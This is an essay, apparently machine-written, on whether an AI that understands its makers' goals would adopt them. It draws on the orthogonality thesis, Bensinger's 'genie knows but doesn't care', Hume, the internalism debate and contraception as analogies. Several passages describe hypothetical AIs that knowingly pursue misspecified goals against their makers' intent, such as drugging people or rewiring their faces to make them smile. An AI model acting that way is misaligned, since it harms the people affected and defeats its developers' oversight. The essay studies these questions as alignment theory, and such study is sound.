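# Human analogies for understanding a goal without adopting it

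## What the human examples are meant to show

AI alignment is the study of how to get artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do what the people who build them intend. One of its oldest questions is how understanding a goal differs from adopting it. Understanding a goal means being able to say what it is and predict what would serve it, whether or not one wants it served. Adopting a goal means being moved to pursue it for its own sake, and not only when it is useful for something else. People often understand goals they haven't adopted. A good tax lawyer, for example, understands what the tax authority is trying to achieve, but may spend a career working against it.

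Some people argue that a very capable AI that really knew what its makers meant would do it, or would at least repair its own goals once it noticed the mismatch. The usual reply points to humans who understand a goal without sharing it, especially people who know what natural selection favours and use contraception anyway, and psychopaths who can say what morality requires but seem unmoved by it. How much these examples prove depends on exactly what the people making the hopeful argument claim.

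### Would a capable AI correct its own goals?

In a common scenario from the literature on AI risk, engineers tell a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any person) to maximise human happiness, and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore (2014) argued in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* that the scenario is incoherent because the machine has to be so clever that nobody can stop it, yet believe that benevolence might mean forcing on people something they violently oppose. He remarked that if a person seriously proposed the drip, we would wonder whether they were sane.

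Loosemore also argued that any reasoning system that works in the real world will know that its reasoning can fail: its concepts have fuzzy edges, its probabilities contain errors, and its searches stop early when computing time runs out. When the programmers protest that the drip is a mistake, they give the machine evidence of such a failure. To carry on anyway, it would have to treat its conclusions as beyond correction, an assumption he named the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He thought no coherent mind could hold that doctrine while knowing it was fallible. A machine built this way would be so unstable that it would most likely notice the contradiction and "spontaneously self-modify to make itself safe".

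Many people assume, without an elaborate argument, that a system able to understand human goals would adopt them. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. A reader commenting on the online reading group post *Superintelligence 12* suggested ordering the AI to make ten paperclips and then stop, without killing anyone or disturbing the world. The reader reasoned that if the machine can't understand the instruction not to kill anyone, there is no reason to suppose it can understand the instruction to make paperclips.

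Rob Bensinger gave the reply its slogan in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He pictured a wisher who asks a genie to fulfil his values, ends up in a heap of ashes, and then proves to himself that this cannot have happened. The wisher reasons that a superintelligent genie would be smart enough to understand him and powerful enough to grant his wish, and that nobody made it hate him. He overlooks the possibility that the genie understands him perfectly well but has no goal that refers to what he meant.

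Bensinger's argument depends mostly on his other point, which is about timing. Programmers write the goals of an early, fairly unintelligent system, which he called the seed. By the time the seed grows into something that understands people, it is already pursuing goals that contain the programmers' mistakes. Telling the seed to switch to the right goals once it can work them out has the same problem, because someone has to write that instruction too. The programmers cannot yet say precisely what the right goals are, and the seed cannot yet fill in what they leave out.

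The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument a year later in his book *Superintelligence*. He imagined an AI that has the goal of making people smile and achieves it by interfering with their facial muscles or brain chemistry. He then raised the objection that such an intelligent machine must know that nobody wanted this. *Superintelligence 12* summarizes his answer, which is that the AI does know, but its goal is to make people smile, not to do what the programmers had in mind. The general claim behind this answer is what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds, with some caveats, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

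Does this answer Loosemore? On the charge of contradiction, I think any fair reader has to say yes.

*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most associated with these scenarios, expects the AI to listen to the protests, update its beliefs, and correctly conclude that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake. But nothing in its goals makes that conclusion matter. "My programmers did not intend this" is a claim about the world, and a drive towards smiling faces is not a claim, so the two cannot contradict each other. There would be a contradiction only if the AI also had the goal of doing what its programmers intended, and whether it has that goal is the point in dispute.

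Loosemore's stronger argument is about design. He said the frightening scenarios assume a machine that stores explicit goal statements separately and reasons logically about how to satisfy them, and that nobody had ever got a machine of that type near human-level ability. He preferred a design in which huge numbers of simple elements settle together into a state that roughly satisfies many weak constraints. In such a system, the same machinery would handle motives and thought, and context would continually influence the motives. He wrote that about seven billion minds of this type already exist, meaning humans. That is a fair point about architecture, but it is awkward for the hopeful side, because the other side also uses humans as its examples of understanding a goal without adopting it.

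### What the genie fails to care about

"Knows but doesn't care" can describe a servant who understands an order and ignores it, or one who carries it out to the letter while knowing that the master wanted something else. Matthew Barnett (2023) insisted in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that Bensinger meant the second kind. Bensinger's genie cares about the goal its programmers wrote and pursues it exactly, but it doesn't care what they intended. Bensinger's essay supports Barnett's reading, since its whole argument about the seed concerns a goal that programmers wrote down badly.

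The quarrel began with GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, which followed instructions sensibly and gave reasonable answers to moral questions. In Barnett's account, which he admitted was a caricature, Bensinger, Yudkowsky and their colleague Nate Soares replied that this should not reassure people who had predicted trouble, because the difficulty had always been making an AI care about human values, not making it understand them. Barnett agreed that they had never doubted that an AI would understand human values. But he thought they had also expected trouble with the separate task of specifying those values, which meant producing an explicit function that rates outcomes about as an ordinary person would. Although he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, it seemed to him well on the way to providing such a function, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome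 was good and read the answer.

The two readings of the slogan fit different human cases. Contraception resembles the case of the literal-minded servant, because people follow appetites that natural selection gave them but that only poorly match what selection favours. The psychopath looks more like the servant who understands the order but doesn't care about it.

*Varieties of Doom* argues, against Bostrom, that AIs will probably understand what we mean by the goals we give them before they are superintelligent. A commenter objected that Bostrom had already granted that AIs would understand, and the passage in question does contain the sentence "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." Both sides have a point, because Bostrom was describing a finished superintelligence and the post was about an earlier stage. If AIs understand what we mean early, their makers can use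 that understanding while they are still shaping the system's goals. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) had already sketched a way to do this. The makers would find the part of the AI's model of the world that represents its operator, extract the operator's preferences from it, and have the system rate outcomes accordingly. Soares added that the difficulty would lie in getting the system to use that information in exactly the right way, so understanding would not be enough by itself.

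### How language models are trained

Bensinger's picture of a programmer typing in a goal does not fit the systems that most people now use. Developers train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. In pretraining, a network with billions of adjustable numbers learns to predict very large amounts of mostly human text, and the numbers are adjusted after each error to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples or documents, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives scores from human raters, another model or an automatic check, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores.

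No one at any stage writes the goal down in a form that the finished system simply executes. During pretraining, a model now learns a great deal about what people mean, before its developers do most of the work on how it behaves. This somewhat weakens the argument about the seed, which relied on the goal coming first and the understanding long afterwards. It leaves open whether the later training makes the model adopt what it already understands or only makes it act as though it had.

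Newer versions of the hopeful argument have adjusted to this. *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* proposes that even a crude approximation to the right goals would correct itself, so long as the AI understands that humans evolved and that they constructed it. A follow-up, *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, looks at how close the starting point must be. This position is more careful than Loosemore's. It concedes that the system must begin with some motive to get its makers' wishes right, which understanding then directs more accurately.

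The human comparison is still in use, though the technology has changed. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares in 2025 why helpful chatbots shouldn't give us hope, he immediately gave an analogy with human evolution.

### The argument, premise by premise

Soares had used that analogy ten years earlier as an argument in its own right. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sexual pleasure for reproduction do not conclude that contraception is abhorrent. For similar reasons, he wrote, a system that understands human intentions is not enough, and its makers must also build it to pursue them. Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps:

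1. A person understands a goal, G.
2. That person does not pursue G for its own sake.
3. So understanding a goal does not guarantee adopting it.
4. So an AI's understanding of its makers' goal gives no guarantee that the AI will adopt it.

Steps 1 and 2 are factual claims about particular people, and either can be false. Step 3 follows logically from them. In its broadest form, the hopeful claim is that whoever understands the goal also adopts it, so one person who understands the goal without adopting it refutes the claim.

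The argument relies on analogy to reach step 4. Someone whose broad claim has been refuted can still hold a narrower one, that for every x, if x is an AI and U(x), then A(x). No fact about humans can refute this, because no human is an AI. Getting from human cases to step 4 therefore requires a further premise, roughly that understanding affects an AI's motives no more strongly than a person's. A critic might reject this premise. People are born with hunger, lust and a taste for status, which compete with anything they later learn, and perhaps a machine without such appetites would have no motives that compete with its knowledge of what its makers want. There are two replies to this, though neither is conclusive. The absence of rival motives is not itself a motive, and training may well leave a machine with odd inclinations of its own.

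Step 4 can also be argued for without human examples. Yudkowsky and Soares do this in *Orthogonality*, a page in the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe someone who can work out how to make tiny titanium cubes very efficiently and does so for money, to feed a family. They then describe a mind in which the same calculations drive action directly, without the family or the money. They argue that if the first mind is possible, so is the second, and that the second could understand ethics thoroughly without being motivated by it. Anyone who accepts this argument needs the human cases only as illustrations. The cases matter more to readers who suspect that it assumes too much about how easily knowledge and motive separate. Those readers will want to see a real mind in which the two have separated, and humans are the obvious place to look.

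The analogy is also loose because an AI's makers had intentions for it. Natural selection shaped humans without intending anything, as Soares acknowledged when he warned against treating it as a person, and morality did not create the psychopath who disregards it.

### What one case can do

An existence proof is a real case that shows something is possible, without showing that it is common or likely. For example, one ostrich is enough to disprove the claim that all birds fly, but not to estimate what share of birds do.

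The human cases count more strongly against some views than others. They refute the view, held by the wisher in Bensinger's essay, that a good outcome follows automatically from enough intelligence. They are much weaker evidence against Loosemore, who wrote of the "most likely outcome" and could accept a few exceptions without contradicting that claim. They hardly count against the idea of a basin of attraction, because it concerns systems that already care a little, and a person who never cared at all is not a counterexample.

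Pessimists face the same limit, because showing that some minds understand a goal without adopting it does not show that AI systems will usually be like that. Yudkowsky and Soares expect things to go badly, but they base this on other arguments. *Orthogonality* states explicitly that the thesis leaves open how hard it is to create an AI with a given objective.

More cases would help less than one might expect. Psychopaths are discussed because they are unusual, so they are a poor guide to how often understanding fails to motivate people. Contraception users are extremely numerous, but one evolutionary history produced all of them, so they count as something closer to one observation than to a billion when predicting how a different process will shape a different kind of mind.

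Still, it is useful to know that understanding a goal doesn't guarantee adopting it. It means an engineer can't justify leaving out a safeguard on the grounds that a clever enough system would see what everyone wanted and do it.

### Three things called understanding

Much of the hopeful argument's appeal comes from the word "understand", which can mean at least three things. A person may be able to describe a goal and answer questions about it. They may be able to predict what would serve it, including in situations that no rulebook mentions. Or they may accept the goal as a reason to do what serves it. The tax lawyer can describe the purpose of a rule and predict which arrangement would defeat it, but she does not treat that purpose as a reason to pay more tax.

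A dangerously capable AI would need to describe and predict human goals well, because it would struggle to outmanoeuvre people whose wishes it didn't understand. The cube-making AI in *Orthogonality* "could ace a written exam on ethics" and would beat humans at working out which action is most moral. It could also predict which jokes a person will find funny without caring about the result. Being capable doesn't require it to accept any of this as a reason to act. Someone who argues that a superintelligence must understand us and would therefore do as we wish is shifting the meaning of "understand" from predicting our goals to accepting them.

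One can repair the argument by insisting that real understanding includes acceptance. Understanding then implies adoption almost by definition, but an AI's skill at predicting people no longer shows that it understands them in this sense, so the argument loses its starting point.

Human examples have to meet the same standard. A man who recites moral rules with no idea how they apply to a new situation fails step 1, so his case doesn't support the argument. A woman who accepts a goal as a reason to act but gives in to temptation isn't a clear example either, because she has some motive to pursue the goal and a stronger one not to. The argument needs someone who can describe and predict as well as anyone but gives the goal no weight of its own. Philosophers have long disputed whether such a person is possible when the goal is a moral one. One contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About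 Machines That Think?* (2015) drew on Hume's law to argue that intelligence alone does not secure good aims, while internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must have at least some motivation to do it.

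## Why knowing a goal might or might not move someone

On the philosopher J. L. Mackie's reading, Plato thought that rulers who had learned what goodness is could safely hold unchecked power, because the knowledge itself would make them pursue the good and would outweigh anything else they wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) quotes this reading and reports that philosophers today uniformly reject so strong a claim. They still dispute whether moral knowledge must move a person at all.

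### Hume on belief and desire

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume made the classic argument that knowledge by itself moves nobody. He gave the example of a merchant who adds up his account with someone because he has a debt to pay or goods to buy. The merchant learns from the arithmetic how much money he needs, but it doesn't give him the wish to pay. More generally, we use reason to discover what causes what, and Hume thought such discoveries could not concern us in the least if we were indifferent to both the causes and the effects. He concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", which for him included quiet preferences as well as strong emotions.

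Hume also argued that a desire cannot conflict with a fact. A belief can be false because it represents the world, but a man's anger, like his thirst or his height, represents nothing. The reply to Loosemore's charge of contradiction relied on the same reasoning. Hume did allow that learning a fact can end some desires. Someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious will stop when he learns that it isn't, and someone who has chosen a useless method will drop it once he sees that it won't work. On this theory, learning more can change a great deal of what a person wants, but only where the desire rests on a mistake, and it doesn't change what the person wants for its own sake.

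Later philosophers, following Elizabeth Anscombe, put the contrast in terms of "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to fit the world, while a desire motivates a person to make the world fit it. A woman who believes her kitchen is clean should give up that belief when she sees dirty plates, but the plates give her no reason to stop wanting it to be clean.

Hume's opponents point out that moral action doesn't feel like this to the person acting. A man who has resisted a strong temptation will usually explain that he thought it was the right thing to do, and won't mention a desire. Russ Shafer-Landau adds the case of a student who wrongly believes she wants to be a lawyer, enrols in law school, and drops out after a summer of carpentry. He thinks her mistaken belief explains her enrolment better than any desire does. Followers of Hume reply that she may have wanted to please her parents,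 or wanted the pay, and that people are bad at reporting their own motives. I doubt examples like these can settle the matter, because each side can always redescribe them to fit its own view.

### Does judging an act right bring a motive with it?

Suppose that on election day you persuade a friend that he morally ought to vote. He thanks you and says he is going home to bed. When you ask about voting, he says he knows he ought to, but doesn't see why that gives him any motive to do it. Bromwich uses this story in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism* to show why many people find motivational internalism natural. This is the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. The motivation may be weak, and other desires may outweigh it, but internalists hold that a person with no motivation at all has not really made the judgment.

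Motivational externalists deny that the connection is necessary. They think a moral judgment moves a person only if they also have a separate desire, such as sympathy or a wish to be a decent person. The externalist David Brink pointed out that such desires may be very common and deeply rooted in human nature. If so, moral judgments would move most people most of the time, and the friend's answer would still baffle us because we rarely meet anyone like him.

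The philosopher Michael Smith thought externalists could not explain why people's motives change so promptly when they change their minds about what is right. If a friend convinces a woman who regularly protests outside an abortion clinic that abortion is permissible, everyone would expect her to stop going. Smith argued that externalists have to explain this by a standing desire to do whatever is right. He called that desire a fetish, because he thought good people care directly about justice and about their friends. Externalists answered that a person can care about these things directly and also care about doing right. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir suggested that a wish to be moral may first prompt someone to help a stranger, and that the wish to help may then continue without it. That answer seems good enough, and it leaves neither side with a clear advantage.

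Smith's main contribution was to show how the internalist's claim collides with Hume's. Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, restates three propositions from his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, each of them plausible when taken alone:

1. Moral judgments express beliefs about a matter of fact.
2. Someone who judges an act right is, other things being equal, motivated to do it.
3. Motivation requires a desire as well as a belief about how to satisfy it, and the two are separate states of mind.

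If moral judgments are beliefs, and they bring motivation with them, then some beliefs guarantee a desire, which Hume's theory seems to rule out. Something apparently has to go. A. J. Ayer denied that moral judgments are beliefs and took them to express attitudes. Philippa Foot denied that they necessarily motivate. John McDowell rejected Hume's theory of motivation. (Smith himself believed that all three propositions could be true together.)

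If Foot was right, a mind that has learned all the facts could know what it ought to do and not care. If Ayer was right, it could know all the facts and still have made no moral judgment, because a moral judgment also requires an attitude. Knowing the facts is enough to move anyone only on a view like McDowell's, or on one like Smith's if the mind is also rational.

Philosophers disagree on the answer. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked English-speaking philosophers around the world about moral motivation, and 1,429 answered. PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* page shows that 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism and 39% externalism, while 12% were undecided.

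### The amoralist

Externalists' favourite argument is about the amoralist, a person who makes moral judgments but is indifferent to them. Brink, quoted on the blog Philosophy, et cetera (2005), wrote that we can imagine someone who regards certain demands as genuinely moral, not merely conventional, "and yet remains unmoved". If such a person is possible, someone can judge an act right without having a motive to do it. The argument therefore doesn't need a real amoralist, and whether psychopaths are amoralists is a separate question.

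Bromwich describes an example that Richard Joyce took from the Marquis de Sade. Eugénie is a well-brought-up girl with a keen moral sense until a group of libertines corrupts her. Afterwards she still calls charity good and debauchery wicked, but now the good repels her and the wicked attracts her. Her use of the words hasn't changed, so it is hard to say she has forgotten what they mean.

The internalist answer goes back to R. M. Hare, who held that amoralists use moral words only "in inverted commas". When they call an act wrong, they mean that other people call it wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a criminal who feels no regret but puts on a show of it in court, admitting to the judge that his crime was "wrong" because he wants a shorter sentence. Smith agreed that amoralists do not really make moral judgments, and said that the best we can say is that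 they try to make them and fail.

Brink complained that this doesn't take the amoralist seriously. James Lenman replied that once internalists can explain the apparently amoral people we meet, there is no reason to believe in Brink's kind as well. He added that insisting the amoralist is conceivable begs the question, because the amoralist is conceivable only if externalism is true. That is fair, but internalists also beg the question if they say Eugénie can't be making real moral judgments solely because she lacks motivation.

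Bromwich tries to break the deadlock by asking what it takes to understand a moral judgment. She thinks externalists assume that a person understands the word "right" if they can pick out the right acts about as reliably as everyone else. She counters with Tyler Burge's story of a man, whom she names Albert, who identifies sofas correctly but believes that they are works of art or religious objects, and that people are deluded in thinking they are made for sitting on. Albert doesn't understand what a sofa is, so correct sorting isn't enough for understanding. But the example doesn't show that an amoralist fails to understand "right" because they lack motivation, and Bromwich grants that an amoralist, unlike Albert, need not hold any strange theory.

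Bromwich also says that internalists can readily accept that an unmoved person may sort acts into right and wrong correctly. Hare's criminal has to know what other people call wrong, or his speech to the judge will fail. So both sides allow for someone who can say what morality requires and apply it to new cases without feeling any motivation to act on it. They disagree about whether that person makes moral judgments. The point they share matters more for AI than the rest of the dispute, because the argument about AI requires only that person's ability, whether or not it counts as moral judgment.

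### Motives that are outweighed or muted

Many people who act against their own moral judgments are not amoralists. Two co-workers might begin an affair while sincerely believing that it is wrong to cheat on their partners. They probably have some motive to stop, but a stronger one to carry on. Philosophers call this weakness of will. It posed no difficulty for Hume, who observed that people often knowingly act against their own interests and defined strength of mind as the victory of calm passions over violent ones. A rough way to distinguish a weak-willed person from an amoralist is to imagine the temptation gone. The co-workers would then be faithful because they think they should be, while an amoralist would not have that reason.

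Michael Stocker wrote in a 1979 paper that a depressed person may see "all the good to be won or saved" and lack the will or desire to pursue it (quoted in Swartzer 2015, *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression*). Alfred Mele imagined a woman, Eve, who has unexpectedly lost her husband and children. She still believes she has a duty to look after her sick uncle, but her depression has left her with no motivation to do it. If someone like Eve is possible, it seems that a sincere moral judgment can fail to motivate the person who makes it.

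But real depression may not fit this description. In *Depression, listlessness, and moral motivation*, Cholbi (2011) argued from empirical evidence that to the extent depressed people are listless, they are unusually so only about their own happiness and well-being, and that their moral judgments still move them. In *Depression and the Good* (Blog of the APA, 2023), a philosopher who had been unable to get out of bed rejected the idea that severely depressed people want nothing. The philosopher had desperately wanted to get up but felt as unable to do so as if handcuffed to the bedposts.

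That kind of experience is also a problem for anyone who uses depression to defend Hume. Swartzer noticed that the argument depends on a hidden assumption, roughly that if a state of mind can ever fail to move someone, it cannot be what moves people in other cases. But depression seems able to stop desires, as well as judgments, from leading to action. By the same test, desires could not be what moves people either, and Hume's theory would fail along with internalism. Depression therefore gives only weak support to the idea that someone can understand a goal and have no motive to pursue it.

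### Internalism for rational people

Smith weakened internalism because of cases like Eve's. On his version, anyone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments* (Strandberg, 2024) lists weakness of will, depression, apathy, addiction and compulsion as the kinds of irrationality Smith had in mind. Smith could then accept that Eve's judgment is sincere and attribute her lack of motivation to her depression.

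The aid worker is a difficult case for this view. After twenty years of helping the sick and poor, she decides that she has done enough and loses all motivation to continue, though she still thinks she morally ought to. She isn't depressed, and she understands what "morally ought" means. An internalist can call her irrational, but the only apparent fault in her reasoning is the lack of motivation that needs explaining.

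Adina Roskies made the worry more general. If being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, then Smith's claim is true but trivial, because it amounts to little more than saying that people who want to do what they judge best will want to do what they judge right. Smith can avoid this by defining rationality differently, but then he has to show that people who are rational in that sense would want to do what they judge right.

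Some internalists have weakened their view further to accommodate people like the aid worker. They say her judgment still counts as moral because similar judgments used to move her. In a version that Jon Tresan has considered, it is enough that such beliefs move people in her community. This would allow even for a lifelong amoralist, as long as others in the community were moved. These views concede nearly everything an existence proof needs, since they allow that a particular person may sincerely make a moral judgment without being moved by it.

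### Knowing what someone else wants

The views discussed so far concern people who judge for themselves that an act is right. Understanding what someone else wants requires no such judgment. It is an ordinary belief about the world, like the belief that an antibiotic will cure an infection, which moves people to take the drug only if they want to be cured or think they ought to be. Internalists have never claimed that such beliefs motivate people by themselves. McDowell and the other critics of Hume were also defending the power of moral beliefs to motivate, and their argument didn't require them to say that knowing another person's wishes makes us share them.

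Suppose Black is a pawn ahead late in a chess game and wants to exchange queens, because an extra pawn is usually harder to stop when there are fewer pieces on the board. White can say what he wants, explain why, and list the moves that would bring the exchange about. She may even spot a way to force it that he has missed. But she moves her queen out of reach, because the exchange would help him win.

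Both players believe that exchanging queens would help Black. Because they want different results, this belief leads Black to seek the exchange and White to avoid it. White may even call the exchange "the right plan" for Black, meaning that it would serve his aim, without being inclined to help him. Understanding his plan better also helps her stop it.

Now suppose that Black is White's young son, who is close to giving up chess, and White decides that she ought to let him win. An internalist would expect this judgment to give her some motivation to allow the exchange, even though her understanding of his plan has not changed.

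So even a strict internalist can accept that an AI might understand its makers' goal without adopting it. To get from "my makers want this" to "I ought to do this", the AI would need a further judgment, such as that it ought to do whatever they want. Learning more about their wishes doesn't supply that judgment, just as studying Black's position for another hour wouldn't make White want to lose.

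Even if the makers' goal is for the machine to do what is right, the machine could learn which acts people call right, and predict their verdicts on new cases, while treating those verdicts as facts about people. An anthropologist can do this with the taboos of a society she doesn't belong to. Internalism would apply only if the machine also judged for itself that those acts were right.

The dispute over internalism therefore matters more for some human cases than for others. It has little bearing on a couple who use contraception, because they may know exactly what natural selection favours but need not judge that it is right. It matters a great deal for psychopaths, because the goal they are supposed to understand without adopting is morality itself.

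### What a rationalist would have to show

Moral rationalists offer the most ambitious defence of the hopeful view. Like Kant, they hold that if an act is morally required, everyone in that situation has a reason to do it, whatever they want. Someone who fully understood why the act was right would see that reason and, if rational, would come to want to do it. On this view, an AI that understood morality deeply enough would not stay indifferent unless it was irrational.

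In Smith's version, an act of the appropriate moral kind is right if we would all want ourselves to do it in those circumstances if we were fully rational, which means knowing the relevant facts and having a coherent, unified set of desires. Suppose a woman believes she would want to keep a promise if she were fully rational, but has no wish to keep it. Smith counted this as a kind of incoherence, and thought a rational person would acquire the desire. He hoped this would let him keep all three of his propositions, because the judgment is a belief, it motivates rational people, and the desire that moves them is still a separate state. But the woman could also remove the incoherence by giving up her belief, so Smith needed to show that the belief was true.

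For that he needed the very strong claim that all fully rational beings would end up with the same basic desires. The agreement had to cover every possible mind whose desires could survive reasoned criticism, including any rational machine. Agreement among humans would not be enough, because even if every actual person wanted only as much pleasure in the world as possible, that would be an accident of what they were like, and other possible minds might want something else.

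In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) concedes that his original argument for this claim failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, named as jokes on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each studies the other's premises carefully and rejects them for reasons he finds satisfactory. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who cares about total welfare, and Shcanlon ends up with a rival theory based on what people owe to one another. We couldn't say which of them had reasoned badly without already knowing what is worth wanting, which is what they were reasoning to work out.

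Smith now tries to argue from what it is to be an agent. Some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging their members. A good parasite is one that lives off its host successfully. He thinks that agents are such a kind, that the best of them are the most able to know the world and act on the reasons there are, and that moral requirements on every reflective agent follow from facts like these. This argument has an advantage over the earlier one because it doesn't start from anyone's moral opinions. But a biologist can know what makes a good parasite without wishing to be one. An agent can't stand outside its own kind in that way, since anything that acts is already an agent, but it may still not care how good an agent it is, and a rationalist has to explain why it must care.

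A newer objection grants the rationalist even more. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, supposes we know for certain that we ought to kill one person to save five. He then describes another standard, "ought-twin", by which we ought-twin not to kill the one. Someone who knows both facts still has to decide which standard to follow. It doesn't help to say that we ought to follow "ought", because we also ought-twin to follow "ought-twin". Clarke-Doane says his point concerns deciding what to do, and would stand whether or not moral knowledge motivates. If he is right, a mind could know every moral fact and still have to decide what to do.

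Even if a rationalist could answer all of this, the result might not be what an AI's makers hoped for. It would apply to minds that are rational in Smith's demanding sense, which involves having the right desires as well as predicting and planning well. Such a mind would care about doing what is right, which may differ from what its makers want. If they asked for something wrong, a perfectly rational machine would understand the request and have good reason to refuse it.

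## Contraception and the knowledge of what evolution selects for

Natural selection shaped human brains by favouring whatever spread genes, and some people who understand this well use contraception anyway. In "Against Nature", an essay for Discover, the psychologist Steven Pinker added that people adopt unrelated children, take vows of celibacy, and put off having a family to get promoted. He thought it was "obviously, crashingly, stunningly wrong" to say that the brain is a fitness maximiser, as the sociobiologists of the 1970s had when summing up their theory.

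### Counting gene copies

Fitness here means inclusive fitness, a measure of how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. A child inherits half of each parent's genes, so it counts as a half. A niece or nephew shares a quarter of a person's genes on average and counts as a quarter, but only if the child would not have been born or survived without that person's help. Otherwise a man's fitness would rise whenever his sister had a child, even if he did nothing to help.

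The "half" may look odd to anyone who has read that chimpanzees share 95% of our genes. Eliezer Yudkowsky explains in his 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter* that the figure counts only genes that vary within a species, because genes that every human already has can't become more common among humans. If you carry an unusual variant, your sister and your child each have an even chance of carrying it too.

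Three ways of leaving gene copies then compare as follows:

- Raising two children: 2 × ½ = 1
- Helping a sister to raise four children she could not otherwise have had: 4 × ¼ = 1
- Fathering 25 children through a sperm bank: 25 × ½ = 12.5

(Strictly, biologists assign fitness to an inherited design and average it over all the animals that have that design. For one person deciding what to do, counting copies is close enough.)

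The figure of 25 comes from *The Morality of Sperm Donation*, an online essay that encourages intelligent men to donate. It cites press reports from the 2010s that the average donor at Cryos, the largest Danish sperm bank, could expect about 25 children, and that some would have more than 100. Other people raise these children and pay for them, and American banks paid donors $50 to $75 per visit. The average Cryos donor would therefore have more than twelve times as many children as a father who spends twenty years and a great deal of money raising two.

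One reason so few men who can do this sum donate is that most of them would fail the tests. Banks reject more than 90% of applicants, mainly because few men have a consistently high enough sperm count. The California Cryobank accepted only 3–5%, and required donors to be at least 5 feet 9 inches tall and to have a degree or be studying for one. Donors must usually come every week for six months to a year, and abstain from sex for two days before each visit.

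These obstacles matter less than they seem to. If a man has a 5% chance of acceptance, his application is worth 0.05 × 12.5 = 0.625 on average, slightly more than having a child, and he only has to fill in some forms and take blood tests. The estimate is rough because it combines American acceptance rates with a Danish average, and there would not be enough recipients if millions of men applied. But that many don't apply, and the banks have so much trouble finding suitable donors that they pay finder's fees. If many men wanted descendants for their own sake, they would be offering to pay the banks.

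### How selection produced drives but no wish for fitness

The usual explanation starts long before any animal could plan. Some of our ancestors happened to like sugar more than others did. They ate more of it, survived lean seasons more often, and left more descendants, who inherited the liking. After thousands of generations, nearly everyone had it. The desire for sex, the wish for status and the love of one's children spread in much the same way, because ancestors who had them left more surviving offspring.

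In each case the animal gets a reward for something immediate that tends to lead to reproduction much later. Yudkowsky describes an animal that eats sweet food in autumn, stores the energy as fat, survives the winter, mates in spring and has young in summer. The animal doesn't need to understand this sequence. An apple tastes good, and the animal only has to work out how to get another.

When human ancestors became able to plan far ahead, they planned how to get more of the rewards they already had. *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives the example of a man who opens his fridge and eats a slice of Swiss cheese. His hunger comes from evolution, but he worked out for himself that he could satisfy it by opening the fridge.

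The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides called such creatures adaptation-executers, meaning that they act on drives that helped their ancestors reproduce, not on a plan to reproduce as much as possible. Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase for another essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, which compares a drive to a screwdriver. A Phillips screwdriver exists because someone wanted to turn screws, but it won't reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw, because that purpose was in the designer's mind, not in the metal. Likewise, people like sugar because it once helped their ancestors reproduce, and they go on liking it even when chocolate is making them ill. *adaptation executors* points out that if taste buds aimed at fitness, a person who had eaten too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

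This also happens outside rich countries. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), the anthropologist Donald Symons gives the example of the Efe, who hunt and gather in the Ituri Forest in central Africa and had recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back, for a supply that lasted twelve hours. The men who smoked tended to be poorer, and poorer men were less likely to find wives. Symons did not find this puzzling, because nothing in the theory of evolution implies that smoking should help anyone reproduce.

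Symons thought that selection couldn't produce a drive for fitness itself. He was answering colleagues such as Robin Dunbar, who had suggested that the many social arrangements within a species might all express a single underlying rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible. Symons compared this to a chess program that consists only of the rule "win", which is correct but doesn't help anyone choose a move. A brain can respond only to things it can detect. For example, selection could not make men sensitive to a woman's age itself, only to visible features that had reliably varied with age among their ancestors. Fitness is harder to detect than age because it depends partly on grandchildren who don't exist yet.

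Yudkowsky is less strict, and thinks a creature that wanted only fitness is possible in principle. It wouldn't need an appetite to make it eat, because it would know that starving animals don't reproduce. But it would need an enormous amount of knowledge, much of which biologists have acquired only in the last century. Selection also works by small changes to animals that already function, so it could not rebuild a brain around a new goal all at once. It was a much smaller step to give planning animals better ways to satisfy the appetites they already had.

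### What learning the theory changes

For most of human history, sex led to children often enough that people who desired sex and felt some affection for their children didn't also need to want to reproduce in order to do so successfully. Contraception lets people have sex without having children, and the brain makes sex enjoyable whether or not it is likely to produce a baby.

Pinker quotes the linguist Derek Bickerton, who contrasted birds that mate outside the pair with human adulterers on the grounds that the birds usually aim to make babies and the humans try to avoid them. Pinker replied that the birds have no such aim, because they don't know that sex leads to babies. Birds and adulterers both want sex, but people know where babies come from and have used that knowledge to have fewer of them.

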